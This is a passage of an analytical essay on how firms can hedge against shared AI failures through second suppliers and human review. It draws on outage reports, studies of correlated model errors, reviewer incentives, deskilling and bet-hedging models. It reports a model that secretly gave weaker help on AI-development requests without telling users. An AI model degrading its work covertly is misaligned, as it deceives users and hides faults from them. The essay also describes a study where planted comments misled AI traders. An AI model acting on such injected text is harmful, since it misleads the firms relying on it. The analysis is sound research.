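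A business that spent less with Anthropic but kept its account would not change Ramp's count. Revenue is more sensitive to such cuts, and Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, mainly because of the suspension, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Growth then recovered, and annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Card payments are consistent with that recovery, as Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI in July. Rivals probably lost most of any gain from the suspension within a month or two.

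Fable 5 sold less well than expected after its return. In its first month back, it accounted for 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of what they spent. Analysts and investors who spoke to Hammond mainly blamed the model's high price and older models' ability to handle most work, rather than the suspension. Opus 4.8 still took 28 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp's figures in Willison (2026).

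A second supplier would also have been less useful than it seemed to a customer that needed the newest models, because competing suppliers with separate computers and models can still be subject to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its latest model, to vetted partners.

Some firms were already using more than one supplier. Okta (2026), a company that manages business log-ins, reports that the share of companies with only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June. The suspension may have contributed, but it came almost halfway through June, and Okta describes an existing trend that was speeding up. Ramp's data suggest that the heaviest users already spread their spending. Among businesses that used platforms offering access to many models, 85.8 per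 cent also paid OpenAI, 93.2 per cent paid Anthropic and 96.4 per cent paid at least one of the two, so about 83 per cent paid both. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI, so they are not a good guide to the typical firm.

Suppliers can also withdraw a service with plenty of warning. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the final day. It then extended the deadline, and in December the companies agreed to continue, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported. Nobody lost access, so there are no losses to compare. But more than two months' notice would have given unprepared customers time to find a substitute, narrowing the gap between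 them and hedged firms.

### When the substitute fails too

Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for Fable 5 in June because the government had banned particular models, but an ordinary technical fault can affect all of a supplier's models at once. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported elevated errors on five named models and on others. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded problems for 78 minutes, although only some users reported them. A customer whose fallback was another Claude model might have found it failing too.

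A customer with a different supplier could have switched, but an outage of that length hardly justifies an expensive hedge. A delegating firm that sells nothing for 78 minutes and never recovers the sales loses about 0.015 per cent of a year's business if it trades around the clock. It would take roughly 120 such outages a year to match the cost of caution in the running example, or about 28 if the firm trades for only 2,000 hours a year. A complete stop of 18 days would lose about 5 per cent of a year's sales. Even if that left the firm permanently 5 per cent smaller, and happened once in twenty years, it would justify a cost of only about 0.25 per cent a year. Much larger losses would require customers to leave for good.

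A failure further up the supply chain can disable several AI suppliers' tools at once. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for many users, and problems continued into the next day. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026), the failure also affected the connectors through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems reach customers' Microsoft accounts. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reports that both suppliers confirmed problems on their status pages. A firm that paid both to search its email or manage its calendar could not solve the problem by switching between them.

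Employees had much the same difficulty, since they could not read the emails either. The electric truck maker Workhorse postponed its quarterly results by four days because of the outage. This kind of failure supports the pessimistic view. However, core messaging and online meetings in Microsoft Teams mostly kept working, so a firm whose staff could work through calls and messages was better off than one whose automated process began with an incoming email. The reports do not compare such firms' losses.

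The next day, Claude had two outages. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that the first lasted two hours and the second about two and a half. Anthropic did not attribute them to Microsoft's failure. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was also having problems, so a firm that kept Claude as a fallback for Copilot could have lost both for part of the day, though the overlap may have been a coincidence.

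The cause of the Microsoft failure also shows why a hedge that passes routine tests may still fail. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration that Exchange Online used. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination would normally have been harmless without the defect. A customer that tested its fallback on a quiet day would probably not have discovered the problem.

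### Services that keep running and are wrong

During an outage, customers usually know within minutes that they need an alternative. If a service keeps running but gives worse answers, they may continue to rely on it even if they pay for a second supplier.

Fable 5 provided a small example before its suspension. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the model would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing advanced language models, and users would see no sign of this. Anthropic said the restriction affected only 0.03 per cent of developers. Ready, who trains small AI models for a travel business, objected that developers who received bad advice could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or the hidden restriction had taken effect.

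Developers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised within two days, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. The company called the hidden restriction "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever a different model handled their request, but it kept the restriction in place.

The restriction was a deliberate policy with a narrow target, so it is not evidence of how often AI systems make silent errors. Anthropic had disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page document. But a supplier can't disclose a fault it doesn't know about, so customers have to discover that kind of fault from the system's answers.

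Silent errors are also harder to study. An outage has a start and an end, so researchers can compare firms' sales before and after it. A model that slightly misprices insurance for a year gives them no such dates, and the losses may appear only when claims arrive. Until then, a hedged insurer that prices correctly might lose customers to delegating rivals whose mistaken prices are lower.

The fire, the floods and the suspension were all visible, so they mainly test whether a firm could get the same thing elsewhere. They provide little evidence about reviewers who check an AI system's answers, because firms didn't need reviewers to detect these failures.

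## Whether human oversight and a second supplier work when they are needed

A firm can pay for a backup for years and then find that it fails when the main system does. The second supplier's model may make the same mistake as the first's, or the human reviewers may have stopped reading closely long ago. Tests of AI models give some idea of how often different models make the same mistakes. There is less evidence on inattentive reviewers, and much of it comes from medicine.

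### How similarly rival models err

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied in how far an asset's price was from its true value, how the price had been moving and what analysts thought. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the rest moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

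The more capable the two models were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two high-capability models from different companies are more correlated than two low-capability models from the same company, but they don't give figures for particular pairs. The eight models they list come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to say much about whether sharing a provider matters. The remaining behaviour can also include sensible reactions to the news, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

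Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured mistakes directly and on a much larger scale. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

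Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. We can check Ross and colleagues' comparison using the published regression coefficients. On Helm, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average should agree on about 74 per cent of their shared errors, compared with about 54 per cent for two models from the same company that are each one standard deviation less accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the figures are 45 and 46 per cent, and the same-company pair would agree more often still if the two models shared an architecture. The claim about capability therefore holds clearly on Helm but not on HuggingFace.

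Some of the agreement between accurate models may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Models sold by different companies can also be practically the same. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that bought one to check the other would have gained almost no extra protection against errors.

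### What a second supplier adds

As in the earlier example, each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, and a failure destroys 90 per cent of the work the supplier handles. A firm that uses one supplier loses about 11.5 percentage points of long-run growth a year to these failures. A firm that divides its work equally between two suppliers loses 45 per cent of its business when one fails and 90 per cent when both do.

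Let $k$ be the proportion of the first supplier's failures in which the second fails too. Both then fail with probability $0.05k$, and exactly one fails with probability $0.1(1-k)$. Compared with using one supplier, the split adds

$$0.05(1-k)\,(2\ln 0.55-\ln 0.1)\approx 0.055(1-k)$$

to long-run growth each year. The last column of the table shows the gain if the firm can instead move all its work to the second supplier as soon as the first one fails.

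| When the first supplier fails, the second also fails | Yearly gain from splitting the work | Yearly gain from an instant switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time (independent) | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| 60% of the time | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Always | 0% | 0% |

These figures leave out the cost of the second supplier. If it costs as much as caution in the running example, about 1.8 per cent a year, splitting the work is worthwhile only if the second supplier also fails less than about two-thirds of the time when the first fails.

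The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues found on Helm is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It should not be used as the value of $k$, which is how often the second model fails at all when the first does. The trading experiment comes a little closer to measuring $k$. Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. If disastrous failures had the same correlation, the second supplier would fail about half the time when the first did, and splitting the work would add 2.8 per cent a year. But ordinary quirks in trading may be a poor guide to disasters.

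The instant switch is worth about twice as much as the split, but only if the firm notices the failure. It can detect wrong answers by sending the same task to both suppliers and comparing the results, but this misses cases where both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

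### The dispute over algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that everyone who makes a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm. The usual warning comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that firms can be similarly vulnerable even when they buy from different suppliers.

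One possible reason is that the models learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors that come from the training data from errors that come from chance in the training process. Retraining helps with the second kind but may not help with the first. Suppose one case in a thousand is of a rare type, and developers train their models on the same thousand examples. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the examples is of the rare type, and then every model may get that type wrong, however many times the developers retrain. If two developers each collected their own thousand examples, the chance that both would miss the rare type would be about 14 per cent. These results concern simple yes-or-no classification, so they explain how a shared blind spot can arise but not how common such blind spots are in commercial models.

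*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, April 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan had helped to formalise the worry five years earlier. The paper considers three objections to monoculture: that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job, that it gives people too little influence over their results in some ways and too much opportunity to game the system in others, and that it wastes information that a variety of algorithms would provide.

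Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the first objection is strong. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both rank the candidates the same way, the second firm hires the runner-up, so one candidate is left without a job, just as when the rankings differ. With random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out in either case. They find the second objection no more convincing, because considerations of influence and gaming support both sides. They accept that variety provides better information if the algorithms are equally good, but argue that a single system combining them all could do at least as well. They are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

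In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that interviews matter mainly because they lead to jobs, and that the number of jobs is the same either way.

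That answer doesn't apply to common-mode failures. When a shared model fails, the number of working firms can fall, because runners-up don't automatically replace the firms that stop. None of the three objections concerns many firms failing at once, so one can accept the whole defence and still worry about such failures.

One of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments for monoculture does apply, however. They suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when every outcome depends on a single algorithm. A fault in a shared model might likewise be easier to find, because it would leave the same pattern in many firms' results, and one correction could fix it at every firm. A shared fault could therefore end sooner than a set of separate faults, even if it did more damage in the meantime.

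Firms that use similar AI models can also turn to the same backup supplier. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated fifty AI agents that each chose among twenty freight carriers every day for a month. On the first day, agents using OpenAI's GPT sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier. Agents using Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini also chose that carrier most often. Dividing the agents among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration, but showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced it by a third. Choosing a popular carrier is not itself a failure, but if agents like these had to find replacements after a factory fire, many firms might place emergency orders with the same supplier, whichever AI company they used.

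### Paying people to look for rare errors

Human reviewers don't share a model's training data, so they may catch errors that two models have in common. But they have to keep checking, and Bastani and Cachon found that motivating them to do so becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, state the problem formally. The AI is wrong with probability $p$. A reviewer who makes an effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$, at a personal cost of $c(e)$. The firm can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus $R$ for each correct answer. The reviewer chooses the effort at which a little more attention would cost exactly what it earned:

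$$R\,p\,q'(e)=c'(e).$$

If $p$ falls to a tenth of its earlier value, $R$ has to be ten times as large to produce the same effort.

Suppose full attention to a task costs the reviewer the equivalent of £1 and catches every error, while half attention costs 25p and catches half of them ($q(e)=e$ and $c(e)=e^2$). The table shows what a firm must pay to get half attention.

| AI error rate | Bonus for each correct answer | Errors caught in 1,000 tasks |
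|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 | 50 |
| 1% | £100 | 5 |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | 0.5 |

The reviewer's effort costs 25p in every row. The bonus has to be so much larger because a reviewer who approves everything still collects it nearly every time. At an error rate of 1 per cent, half attention raises the chance of a bonus only from 99 to 99.5 per cent.

More elaborate pay rules, such as a reward for accuracy over a whole batch of tasks, may slow the rise in pay. But Yin and colleagues prove that such rules cannot stop the rise as long as pay depends only on accuracy and the firm cannot fine its reviewers. The reviewers in this model care only about money and effort. Pride in the work would lower the necessary bonus, but the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarizing Bastani and Cachon's research, says professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails.

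According to the same summary, a sensible manager might respond by delaying adopting better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or relying on the AI and accepting occasional failures. A hedged firm that makes the last choice becomes a delegating one.

Yin and colleagues propose that firms deliberately plant some wrong AI answers among those given to reviewers and pay a bonus for each one corrected. In the example, if one task in twenty contains a planted error, a bonus of £20 is enough to produce half attention. The average cost is 50p per task, however reliable the AI becomes. But as real errors become rarer, the cost of catching each one rises, from £10 when the AI is wrong on a tenth of tasks to £1,000 when it is wrong on a thousandth. This may be good value in medicine but not in marketing.

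The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Firms can reuse mistakes that their AI has made before, but a common-mode failure may well be of a new kind, and reviewers who are good at spotting the earlier mistakes could miss it.

Lax oversight might still catch a large, sudden failure. Suppose a reviewer catches only one error in twenty, and a faulty update then makes every answer wrong. If each error is equally easy to spot, the chance that the reviewer will miss a hundred in a row is less than 1 per cent. But if all the answers are wrong in the same plausible way, a reviewer who accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

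### Whether people lose the skill

Human oversight is of little use if the person watching the system can no longer do the task, however attentive they are. The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The main evidence of lost skill in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), is a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after doctors began using AI routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

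A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
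| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. A trial of 13 doctors could easily miss a small effect, but it provides some evidence about large ones. The fall in the earlier study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors in Norway and from 0.79 to 1.34 for less experienced ones. The trial is therefore hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the earlier one, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

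There is some evidence that AI can help people learn. In a small retrospective study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

These doctors carried out every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out. That continued practice may be why the Norwegian doctors lost so little. Staff at a delegating firm may get no practice at all. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the judgement that comes from drafting them. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any such loss, but it reasonably recommends that people who work with AI should regularly do the task without it, as pilots do with autopilot. This practice would add to what a hedged firm pays for caution.

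### Why it may be harder to go back

If skill does fade, a firm that regrets delegating may not be able to reverse the decision on the same terms. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models this for investment managers who choose between AI signals and human judgement. In the model, AI becomes more attractive as more managers use it, partly because a manager who does badly with a different strategy from the rest risks dismissal. Once this career pressure passes a critical level, the market jumps from a mix of AI and human judgement to almost universal use of AI.

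In the model, the errors in human judgement grow in every period in which people rely on AI. This makes returning to human judgement less attractive, so the pressure has to fall further below the level at which managers abandoned it before anyone returns. For example, managers might abandon human judgement when the pressure reaches 10 but not return to it until the pressure has fallen to 6. If human skill stayed the same, the market would jump back as soon as the pressure fell below 10. The gap between the two levels widens the faster skill fades and the longer people have relied on AI.

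Recovery can be slow in a version of the model where people learn from practice. Suppose a team forgets a tenth of what it knows each year, and a full year of practice adds 10 points, so that constant practice keeps its skill at 100. After ten years without practice, its skill is about 35. Full practice then raises it only to about 77 after ten years, and to 95 after more than 24. These rates are invented, and real teams can hire experienced people or relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

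Meng and Chen prove that, within the class of models they study, there is no gap between leaving and returning unless something accumulates while firms rely on AI. This could be lost skill, but a firm that has closed its review department and discarded its procedures faces the same obstacle, even if its former reviewers remember everything. The paper's data on the holdings of 10,957 investment institutions help show whether AI users behave alike, but not whether their staff have lost skill. The colonoscopy trial suggests the gap could be small where people keep doing the work themselves.

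By the time a failure happens, human judgement might be so poor that each firm would still do better with the AI, which makes the market less likely to correct itself.

### Outages, silent errors and attacks

No single hedge does well against every kind of failure.

| | Second supplier | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Strong, if it does not share the failed infrastructure | Helps only if people can do the work themselves |
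| Silent error | Catches only errors on which the models differ | Helps if reviewers are attentive and skilled |
| Attack on one supplier's computers | Much the same as for an outage | Much the same as for an outage |
| False information given to every model | Probably weak | Depends on reviewers having other sources |

For outages, a second supplier is usually a better choice than human review, because reviewers have no output to check and can't keep a large automated service running themselves. Firms that have reviewers but no second supplier may lose nearly as much business as delegating firms.

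The evidence that people catch silent errors is discouraging, though this is where human oversight should help most. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which bad AI advice misled even doctors trained to use AI. Routine use in hospitals had also not revealed the failings of a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors may recognise one absurd warning, but they need statistics on many patients to see that the warnings are poor in general.

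Ross and colleagues also tested an attack in their trading study. They simulated markets with different proportions of AI traders and traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary market commentary, AI traders moved prices closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments that claimed the displayed estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told it to trade on a lower one. In markets with only AI traders, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders.

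This happened with two Claude models and one Gemini model, each tested in a separate market. A firm that split its trading between Anthropic and Google would probably have had little protection. The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better, because the random traders ignored all information and so couldn't be deceived. A human reviewer who read the same eight comments might have believed them too. Oversight would be more useful if the reviewer could check the asset's value against a source the attacker hadn't reached.

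Human oversight and a second supplier can also work together. Suppose a firm sends the same 1,000 tasks to two suppliers and uses the first one's answers unless the two disagree. Each supplier gets ten tasks wrong. Five of these are the same tasks, and on three of those five both suppliers give the same wrong answer. The three-in-five share matches the 60 per cent agreement on Helm, but the number of shared errors is an assumption. The suppliers then disagree on twelve tasks, and the first one is wrong on seven of them.

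If reviewers see only those twelve tasks, the error rate in their work rises from 1 per cent to 58 per cent. By the earlier calculation, the bonus needed for half attention falls from £100 to about £1.70 per correct answer, so the firm could afford much closer attention. Reviewers would never see the other three errors unless the firm also had them check some of the tasks on which its suppliers agreed. Other firms using similar models would probably make those errors too.

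## Whether cautious firms last until the failure comes

A practice can disappear before its advantage in long-run growth takes effect. Suppose caution costs 8 per cent a year, and each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure that destroys 90 per cent of delegating firms' business. Under the long-run condition, hedged firms then outgrow delegating firms by about 3.5 per cent a year. But they gain ground only in failure years and fall behind in all the others.

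Suppose also that hedged firms exit once their size relative to delegating firms falls to 30 per cent of its starting value, perhaps because their owners sell up or large customers stop considering them. Without a failure, they reach that point in $\ln(1/0.3)/0.08$ years, or about 15. The chance of no failure in 15 years is $0.95^{15}$, or 46 per cent. Even after 15 years without a failure, the chance of one in the sixteenth year is still 5 per cent.

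### How long hedged firms can wait

Hedged firms that survive until the first failure may still exit during a later quiet spell. To find the total chance of exit at a cost of caution $c$, we choose a positive number $r$ so that their relative size, raised to the power $-r$, is on average the same next year as this year:

$$e^{cr}\,(0.95+0.05\times 10^{-r})=1.$$

This quantity starts at 1. It equals $0.3^{-r}$ if hedged firms exit, and shrinks towards zero if they grow without limit. Its average can stay at 1 only if the chance of exit is $0.3^{r}$.

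| Cost of caution per year | Years to exit without a failure | Chance of no failure by then | Chance of ever exiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 67 | 3% | 3% |
| 4% | 30 | 21% | 24% |
| 8% | 15 | 46% | 65% |
| 11% | 11 | 57% | 95% |

Firms with cheap hedges nearly always last until the failure comes. But with losses of 90 per cent, whether the failure hits firms together or separately changes which practice wins only if caution costs between 4.6 and 11.5 per cent a year. As the cost increases across that range, the chance that hedged firms exit before the failure rises from 30 per cent to near certainty. Bet-hedging theory's most distinctive prediction therefore applies where hedged firms are least likely to last.

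How long hedged firms last also depends on when their owners give up. If owners give up when relative size falls to 70 per cent, hedged firms facing a cost of 8 per cent last only four and a half years, and the chance of no automation failure by then is about 80 per cent.

### Hedging half the business

*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* proves that when two strategies compete, the one with the higher long-run growth rate eventually takes a permanent lead. In one of its simulations, the lead last changed after more than 500 generations. The paper therefore also compares strategies by their chance of being ahead at the end of a contest of fixed length.

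On this measure, which firm is likely to be ahead depends on how long they compete. At a cost of 8 per cent, the delegating firm is more likely than not to be ahead after any period of up to 13 years. From 14 to 28 years, the hedged firm is more likely to be ahead, because a single failure is enough to put it there. At 29 years the hedged firm needs two failures, and the delegating firm is ahead with a probability of 57 per cent.

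The strategy with the highest possible long-run growth does better than this suggests. The paper proves that if the two competitors' starting sizes also vary by chance, this strategy is an equilibrium for contests of any length, meaning that when both use it, neither can improve its chances by switching. A low risk of extinction along the way doesn't change the result.

For firms, that strategy is usually a mixture. At a cost of 8 per cent, the best mixture delegates about 47 per cent of the business. While nothing goes wrong, a firm that restores this mixture every year loses only about 4.2 per cent a year to fully delegating rivals and takes nearly 29 years to reach the exit point. Its chance of ever reaching that point is 30 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a fully hedged firm. A board under pressure to drop its hedge might therefore keep half of it and still have a good chance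 of lasting until the failure.

### Rare events and small industries

Luck can eliminate a good strategy from a small population before the event that would reward it. King and Masel (2007) worked out when this matters in *The Evolution of Bet-Hedging Adaptations to Rare Scenarios*. In a population of $N$, a rare environment arrives at rate $\theta$, and hedging gives an advantage of $s$ when it does. Selection favours hedging by a ratio of at least $R$ if, approximately,

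$$sN>\log R \quad\text{and}\quad \theta N>\sqrt{R}.$$

One type replaces another by luck alone in roughly $N$ generations, so about $\theta N$ rare events happen in that time. If $\theta N$ is well below one, the replacement is usually complete before hedging has helped anyone.

Suppose we treat each firm as an individual and each year as a generation, and require a ratio of 10. An event that comes once in twenty years then requires at least 64 firms, and one that comes once a century requires at least 317. The condition on $s$ is much easier to meet, since an advantage of 0.5 requires only five firms. A failure can therefore be too rare to preserve caution in a small industry, however much damage it does.

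These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a generation. If firms replace one another about once a decade, $\theta$ for the twenty-year event is about 0.5, and seven firms are enough. King and Masel's model also makes the simplifying assumptions that mutations are rare and that both the environment and the organisms switch in one direction only. The conditions contain no separate term for a yearly cost of caution. Adding one would presumably make them harder to meet.

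Zhou and Xue (2022), in *Effect of Compositional Fluctuation on the Survival of Bet-hedging Species*, study two species that share a population of fixed size. If one has a constant advantage $s$ and starts with a share $x$, its chance of taking over is

$$\frac{1-e^{-2sNx}}{1-e^{-2sN}}.$$

A species that has a 2 per cent advantage and starts as a tenth of the population takes over about 34 per cent of the time in a population of 100, and 98 per cent of the time in a population of 1,000.

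Zhou and Xue simulated a hedging species that started with a tenth of a population of 100. The mixture most likely to survive grew more steadily than the one with the best long-run growth. They also identify a risk specific to species that hedge by producing several types. Each individual's type is partly random, so a small population often has the wrong mixture. A company with three divisions has a similar problem if it must delegate or hedge each one as a whole, because it can't delegate 47 per cent of its business.

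### Winners that later die out

Delegating firms can also win the whole market and then collapse. *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) simulates this with bacteria of two kinds, A and B. Occasionally a disaster kills every A or every B. A strain protects itself when some of its offspring switch to the other kind. The environment supports only 1,000 bacteria, so one strain's growth leaves less room for the others.

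On their own, strains whose offspring switched kind at least 10 per cent of the time rarely died out in 100,000 rounds, while strains that switched 2.5 per cent of the time or less always did. Libby and Ratcliff then put strains together and made 99 per cent of disasters hit the same kind as the previous one. In more than 99 per cent of contests, a strain that switched 1 per cent of the time beat one that always switched. The frequent switcher kept producing offspring that the next disaster killed, and the slow switcher's offspring took their places. Eventually a disaster hit the other kind, and the winner died out.

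Timing explains the result, because the slow switcher eliminated its rival at least ten times faster than disasters destroyed the slow switcher. When Libby and Ratcliff let switching rates evolve under the same conditions, every population died out, but only six of 1,000 did when each disaster was equally likely to hit either kind.

An industry would resemble the first case if nearly all its troubles were familiar ones that delegating firms handle well, such as labour shortages or rising wages. Delegating firms would gain an advantage from each one, and the hedged firms might all be gone by the time the AI failed. The comparison is loose because a board, unlike these bacteria, can respond to a warning by restoring human review.

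### Many separate markets

Frank uses a model by Levene to explain why both types can survive when they compete in many separate places. If there are $K$ independent places, random changes in the overall mix have only $1/K$ of the variance they would have in one place. With many places, these changes are so small that the advantage of being rare outweighs them, and the mix of types stabilizes.

Suppose each market has its own 5 per cent yearly chance of a failure that halves delegating firms' business and leaves hedged firms unharmed. In a single market, hedged firms eventually win if caution costs less than about 3.5 per cent a year, and delegating firms win if it costs more. With very many markets, both kinds of firm persist at any cost between 2.5 and 4.9 per cent. Hedged firms settle at about 68 per cent of the market if caution costs 3 per cent, and at about 24 per cent if it costs 4.

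This calculation assumes that every market recovers its usual size after a failure, that firms using each practice enter all markets in the same overall proportions each year, and that the failures are independent. If the correlation between failures is 0.5, fifty national markets average out only about as well as two independent ones.

Firms moving between markets can also protect delegation. Libby and Ratcliff linked several populations by occasional migration. Two populations were enough to save the slow switcher, because survivors from one repopulated the other. With ten populations, more migration allowed slower switching to evolve. Similarly, if foreign firms that delegate can quickly enter a market where the local ones have just collapsed, hedged firms there have less time to benefit.

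Caution can be an advantage even when failures hit firms separately, if the firms compete in small groups. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, modelled individuals that compete only with their neighbours, with each vacancy going to a neighbour's offspring in proportion to that neighbour's success. If the group competing for a vacancy is small, separate risks don't average out within it, however large the whole population is. They found that the structure made no significant difference when risks were shared.

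In a hypothetical market, one hedged firm and one delegating firm compete for a customer. Caution reduces the hedged firm's capacity by 8 per cent, and a failure destroys 90 per cent of the delegating firm's. If each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it can supply, the hedged firm wins 50.1 per cent of the time, although its rival can supply about 3.5 per cent more on average. In a large market split evenly between the two practices, hedged firms would win only 49.2 per cent of customers. The difference is tiny, but it accumulates, and it might help caution survive among local firms with only one or two competitors.

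### Whether firms compound as populations do

All of this assumes that success multiplies over time. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes in the frequency, scope, and intensity of environmental extremes* simulated animals exposed to rare floods. They evolved to nest either on the ground or just above flood level, depending partly on how their success accumulated.

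A firm grows much as a population does if it reinvests all its profits, but not if it pays them out. Suppose a delegating firm and a hedged firm each have capital of 100, earn 12 and 8 a year respectively, and pay it all to shareholders. After fifteen years without a failure, the delegating firm's shareholders have received 60 more than the hedged firm's, but both firms still have capital of 100. Caution has cost the hedged firm's owners money without shrinking their firm, so that firm may last much longer than the earlier calculation implies.

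Outside finance weakens the link between profit and growth. After five good years, a delegating firm can raise far more money than it has earned, and so pull ahead by more than 8 per cent a year. A hedged firm with a patient backer can keep going long after it would have had to exit if it relied on its own profits. Firms can also raise money after a failure to replace part of what they lost.

Imitation usually leads cautious firms to give up hedging sooner. If firms copy whichever practice did better over the previous five years, hedging looks better only when those years include a failure, which happens about 23 per cent of the time. Firms would have to look back at least 14 years for hedging to look better more often than not. If one hedged firm in ten switches to delegation in each quiet year, only about a fifth still hedge after 15 such years, and those firms may also have shrunk.

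Managers have similar reasons to look ahead only a few years. A chief executive who expects to stay for five years has a 77 per cent chance of leaving before a failure. If so, dismissing the reviewers brings five years of better results and leaves the risk to a successor. Deferred pay could counter this, but the deferral would have to be long. Even if the company could reclaim a bonus for ten years, there would be a 60 per cent chance of no failure in that time.

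### What market selection theory assumes

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied whether markets leave wealth with people who judge risks correctly. They modelled investors who repeatedly divide their wealth among assets. If all investors save the same proportion, those who maximise average logarithmic growth end up with nearly all the wealth. They can drive out even an investor with accurate beliefs who takes more or less risk than maximising that growth requires.

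Their *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) lets investors choose how much to save. It assumes complete markets, in which people can buy a contract that pays out in any specified event, such as the failure of a particular AI model next year. It also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Attitudes to risk then have no effect on who survives in the long run. The investors who survive are those with the highest value of

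$$\ln\beta_i-\sum_s p_s\ln\frac{p_s}{p_{i,s}},$$

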